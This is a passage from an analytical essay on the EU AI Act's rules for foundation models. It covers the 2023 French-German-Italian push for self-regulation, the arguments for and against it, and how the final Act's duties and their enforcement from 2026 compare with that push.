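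- Providers would publish technical data sheets, usually called model cards, with information about the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies.
- A European body would be responsible for AI governance and would draw up guidelines.
- There would be no sanctions at first. The EU would set up a system of penalties only after repeated breaches of the code and an analysis of what had gone wrong.
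- European standards would help the rules keep up with the technology.

The governments presented the codes as a solution "for the interim period" that would avoid untested norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). A parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war."

Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions, and dismissed the proposal as "lofty ethical principles" with no external check. This criticism is overstated, since the paper provided for a European body and eventual sanctions. But a company could have broken the code several times before anyone started to design the penalties.

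### Three weeks to an agreement

According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission proposed a compromise text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The text did not end the deadlock. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that, at a technical meeting on 27 November, the Parliament's negotiators said they could accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic duties, such as giving other companies the technical information they needed to comply. They also wanted binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

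Outside groups were lobbying hard by then. Amnesty International told the three governments to stop delaying the negotiations, and six technology and industry organisations asked for "a process of co-regulation". On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that an Act that left out foundation models would be a "historic failure".

Spain presented a new compromise the same day, this time with binding rules. Philipp Hacker described it at a 7 December press briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). The final trilogue had started the day before and was still going on, but the negotiators seemed to have settled the question of foundation models. Hacker thought they had probably used the Spanish text, which would mean the three governments had failed to keep binding rules out of the Act. The institutions agreed on the whole law on 8 December.

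### The case for leaving the models out

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the three governments. In the press statement *Künstliche Intelligenz* (23 November 2023), Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, argued that the tiered approach abandoned the Act's basic idea of sorting AI by risk. He argued that the tiers would instead sort it by model size, which does not measure risk.

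Wintergerst also argued that a model provider can neither predict nor fully prevent the effects of applications that other companies build. He wanted legislators to put thoroughness before speed, because the EU's data protection law had left companies with legal uncertainty even after five years. He warned that a rushed law might drive Europe's AI companies and experts abroad.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 smaller companies, agreed that the Act should concentrate on high-risk applications. It called tiers based on computing power impractical and inflexible. It warned that European developers might face prohibitive costs or have to reveal trade secrets, and said that existing law already covered copyright.

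But the association disagreed with the governments on what model providers owe the companies downstream. Many of its members use other companies' models and have little money for compliance. Without good documentation of a model, they would have to pay for expensive workarounds and face a liability risk they could not manage. Some would give up on the technology, and European model developers would lose them as customers. Others would turn to the developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal claims. The association therefore supported a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for model developers, whereas the three governments would have left such matters to the code. It also welcomed the duties towards downstream companies in the Commission's compromise.

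### What Küspert's texts can answer

Küspert does not seem to have commented publicly on the three-country paper. The value-chain essay came out nine months before it and the risk brief four months before it, so neither is a reply. The arguments in both can still be applied to the paper, but they are her co-authors' as much as hers.

Maham and Küspert have a good answer to the claim that the risks lie in the application. They argue that applications inherit flaws from the model, and that some of these are "difficult, if not impossible" for downstream developers to mitigate. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the same point at the December briefing, comparing the model to a mountain spring contaminated with lead. She said it would be odd to make every household install a filter and leave the spring alone, although she wanted rules for both models and applications.

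The governments partly conceded that the model itself carries risks by including published bias studies of it in their proposal. There would be little reason to publish these if the risks lay only in applications. The model cards were also supposed to state a model's intended uses, but as Küspert and colleagues point out, the purposes of a general-purpose model are not fully determined. A provider could therefore have listed only a few harmless ones.

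However, the inherited-flaws argument only shows that somebody has to deal with risks in the model, which a code of conduct could also require. Hacker objected to self-regulation more directly, arguing that a company can leave when it loses interest, as Elon Musk's Twitter had done. He was presumably thinking of the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which Twitter left in May 2023. The comparison is not exact, because the three governments called their code mandatory and might not have let anyone leave. But a company that stayed in and ignored the code would have faced no penalty at first either.

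In the spring, Hacker had criticised Article 28b for treating every foundation model as high-risk, but by December he thought the expected minimum rules were too weak. He wanted every provider to take measures on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety, since models less capable than GPT-4 could also pose significant risks.

Küspert and her co-authors largely accept the premise that providers cannot foresee every use. But their essay distinguishes "use-agnostic" risk management, which some providers already carried out, from checks in the context of use, which are the downstream company's job. A provider can test a model's general accuracy, robustness and security without knowing who will use it. For example, it can check whether the model reveals phone numbers from its training data, regardless of whether a customer later builds a tutoring app or a legal search tool. Bitkom was right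 that providers can't fully prevent harm, but the Parliament had only asked them to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" risks.

Wachter went further than either text. She said that if a technology has so many uses that nobody can assess the risks, it must be high-risk by definition. This would again put nearly every capable model in one category, which the legislators were trying to avoid.

The texts are weakest on model size. Maham and Küspert write that risks grow with a model's size, an assumption Bitkom disputed, and their evidence supports it for only some of the nine risks they map. Still, Bitkom's objection does not justify self-regulation. If size is a poor measure, legislators can look for a better one or give all providers the same duties, as the Parliament had originally proposed. The value-chain essay doesn't propose any tiers.

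### What would it cost European developers?

The essay does not really answer the economic objection. Küspert and colleagues want compliance methods to suit different business models, so that trustworthiness remains "a competitive advantage for AI providers rather than a liability", but they do not estimate what the rules would cost. The risk brief's market overview mentions Aleph Alpha among the smaller developers but does not discuss whether such a company could afford to comply.

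Leicht (2023), writing with Dominik Hermle in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, gave the reply that the two texts lack. They argued that Europe would probably not produce globally competitive model providers and that its AI companies would mostly keep building on other people's models. A law that places the duties on model providers therefore relieves far more European companies than it burdens. The German AI Association's worries about its downstream members support this part of the argument.

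The argument would not have reassured the French and German governments, because it depends on a forecast that they were unlikely to get a leading AI company of their own. They had every reason to reject that forecast, since they hoped Mistral and Aleph Alpha would compete with the American companies.

Hacker's reply holds even if the forecast is wrong. He cited a new study by The Future Society, a non-profit, which estimated the cost of developing a top model at about €60 million. Complying with the Parliament's proposal would add around 1%, or roughly €600,000. Hacker thought that Aleph Alpha and Mistral could afford this, especially as the rules mostly required what good developers already did. He also said that companies that want to compete at the top level have to follow the rules that apply there.

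The 1% figure, however, applies to very expensive models. Some compliance costs, such as legal advice and documentation, do not shrink in proportion to the model's cost, so a developer that spends €2 million on training could pay a much larger share. This is a reasonable argument for lighter duties on smaller developers, which a tiered law can provide, but a weaker one for exempting the largest.

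### A stopgap or a substitute for law

Neither of Küspert's texts rejects voluntary rules. In a passage on how the law should define general-purpose AI models, the value-chain essay says that "a temporary code of conduct might be needed" while methods of benchmarking and measuring them mature. The risk brief mentions, without objection, a proposed transatlantic code of conduct for generative AI and other voluntary commitments meant to "bridge the time" until the AI Act applied. Maham and Küspert expected that to take two to three years.

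The brief and the three-country paper both describe an interim period, but only the brief commits to ending it with a law that places direct duties on providers. Its code fills the gap until then, and companies know that the law is coming. The three governments proposed a code in place of those duties. Stricter rules might follow if companies misbehaved often enough, but the paper set no date for them and nobody could count on them.

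The essay's sentence is closer to the governments' position, because it makes the end of the code depend on scientific progress. Methods of measuring AI could take many years to mature, so a supporter of self-regulation could have quoted the sentence in November 2023. But the essay also calls for uniform requirements for the models and oversight by expert regulators. Its authors most likely saw the code as a supplement to a law whose definitions were still imprecise.

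### The rules in the final Act

The final Act imposes binding duties on all providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, they must keep technical documentation, give downstream companies the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers get some exemptions.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks they must address.

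The Parliament had wanted every provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The final Act requires such broad risk management only for the most capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes this change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. Smaller European developers therefore avoided the most demanding duties, so the three governments got part of what they wanted.

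The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Hacker, who preferred 10²⁴, Spain had first suggested 10²⁶, which would probably have left out GPT-4. Bitkom's objection to size as a measure of risk still applies to this threshold, but the Act does not rely on the threshold alone. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding it. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and under its guidance a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

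### From code of conduct to code of practice

The Act still uses codes of practice, but as a way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can sign it or comply in another way. A company that leaves the code still has all its duties under the Act, which answers Hacker's objection.

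The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission does not have to wait for repeated breaches, as it would have had to under the three-country paper. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission can also cut off a company's access to the EU market.

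The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a reporting channel where downstream companies can complain about a model.

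It is too early to judge how strict the office will be. A Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. McNeil reports that the office was hiring 38 more people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

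The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, has since changed other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

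The Omnibus did not delay enforcement against model providers, so in December 2026 the EU can fine the developer of a foundation model even though most of the rules for high-risk applications do not yet apply. The three governments had wanted the Act to concentrate on applications and leave the models to a code. Providers still have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.
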